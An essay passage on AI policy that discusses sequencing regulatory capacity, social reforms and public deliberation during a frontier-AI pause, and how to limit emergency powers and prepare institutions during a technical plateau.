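Laws that require safety tests do little if too few people can run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an OpenAI policy blueprint that calls for a stronger CAISI and a national strategy for computing, biodefence and cybersecurity. It argues that the blueprint reads as a list of duties but "is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

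CAISI would have to hire experts before it could develop reliable tests, and develop those tests before it could license outside auditors. If each step took six months, all three would take the SAFE AI Act's full 18 months. The bill's delay therefore has a practical reason, but Congress could fund the hiring and the tests now, without waiting to agree on the rest.

Some defences are useful whichever model comes next. After disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the US National Security Agency called in early December for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. Replacing encryption in banks, hospitals and power stations takes years, so even a long pause would leave little time to spare. A criminal with an excellent AI model would still have to obtain physical materials, so governments could also require DNA synthesis companies to check every order for dangerous sequences, as many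 already do voluntarily.

### Social reform and technical work

Sanders's bill on data centres would make new laws on jobs and wealth a condition for resuming construction. The argument for passing these laws first is that voters have more bargaining power during a pause, because labs and their investors want permission to go on and can be asked for something in return. Once work resumes, the companies have less reason to agree, and AI may soon make workers easier to replace. Perfectly aligned AI wouldn't solve this, since it might serve the few people who own it.

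Lifland and the model treaty put technical safety first. On this view, arguments about sharing AI's profits will be irrelevant if humanity loses control of AI, and a society that keeps control can reform its taxes later.

Governments can pay for safety research and social policy at the same time, because the first needs interpretability researchers and the second needs labour economists. The two do compete when legislators choose the conditions for ending the pause, because a condition like Sanders's could prolong it after labs had made their models safer. It would be better to pass social laws during the pause, while voters have leverage, and tie the restart to safety evidence alone. That restart rule gives up some of the leverage, and people who see inequality as the main danger will think it a bad trade.

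According to Axios, Anthropic has proposed economic measures including wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net. When someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays part of the difference. An American program paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. In 2024 the economist Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found that the program helped people return to work and estimated that it paid for itself.

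Wage insurance helps only while there are other jobs to take, so it would suit a pause near today's level of AI. It would be almost useless in the 2030s that Plan A describes, where every citizen instead receives a dividend funded by permits for computing power. Governments don't know which of these futures they face. Both would need a payment system, so governments could set that up first and decide the amounts later.

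### Asking the public

How much risk to accept before restarting is partly a moral question, and safety experts have no special authority to answer it. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. A poll can't easily show how long people would wait, or how much medical progress or income they would give up.

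Ireland used a better method for another divisive issue, abortion. In 2016 and 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge spent five weekends hearing evidence, then recommended relaxing the country's ban. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. A similar assembly could consider how much danger justifies another year's delay, and finish well within a one-year pause. Legislators would still decide, but they would know what people thought after hearing both sides.

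### Powers that outlast the pause

Officials who can stop a dangerous model quickly can also stop a harmless one for a bad reason. In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic from defence work and forced it to withdraw two models. Even if both decisions were justified, a lab that had criticised the president could reasonably fear the next one. Chip tracking and limits on research also create records that a government could use to watch scientists, companies or political opponents.

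Emergency powers tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran in November 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it for more than 45 years. Under American law, an emergency ends unless the president renews it each year, but renewal takes little more than a notice.

An expiry date works better if Congress has to vote for an extension. In 2001, Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act a four-year limit. It extended them repeatedly, and some didn't lapse until 2020, when legislators couldn't agree. An expiry date alone is therefore weak protection.

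Congress could let an emergency AI order last 30 days and require officials to persuade a court before extending it. The court could see secret evidence, and the public would get at least a summary. The agency's powers should cover only the training and use of frontier models, and the law should forbid officials to use chip records for any other purpose. Under these rules, an order against a dangerous model would occasionally lapse because officials couldn't assemble their evidence in time. A longer first order would reduce that risk but make abuse easier.

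Congress should also decide in advance who can end the pause, since regulators have an incentive to keep waiting. An independent panel could publish a judgment on whether labs had met the exit condition, and the pause would then end after a fixed period unless Congress voted to continue it.

### Policy during a plateau

In a technical plateau, governments would have no agreement to enforce. Fewer voters would worry about AI, because a system that hasn't improved for two years gets little news coverage. Legislators would be tempted to turn to other problems, and labs with shrinking profits would argue against expensive rules.

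A plateau is a good time to build institutions. CAISI could test models that weren't about to become obsolete, and auditors could gain experience before the stakes rose. Diplomats might find an agreement easier to reach, because neither country would be giving up a lead it expected to grow within months. If progress then resumed without warning, officials would already have staff, legal powers and a working hotline.

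The objection is that legislators would write rules for the wrong technology. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it hardly considered general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and legislators had to add rules for such models that depended partly on how much computing power developers used to train them. Six weeks after the Act came into force in August 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which got much of its ability from thinking for longer rather than from a bigger training run. A plateau caused by a lack of ideas is especially likely to end with a method that legislators did not foresee.

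Pandemic preparations suggest how to respond. Britain's main plan before 2020 was for influenza, and its official inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. After handling a MERS outbreak badly in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In 2020 it approved its first COVID test about two weeks after its first case. Unlike the British plan, the Korean law didn't depend on guessing the disease, so it was useful for any new virus.

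The AI equivalent of the Korean law is a well-staffed agency with the power to inspect any frontier developer, demand information and order a short halt. Legislators could leave technical limits, such as the size of a training run or the length of a waiting period, to rules that the agency must review every year. That gives unelected officials more discretion, which is a reason to put the time limits and court review into the law itself while nobody is in a hurry.
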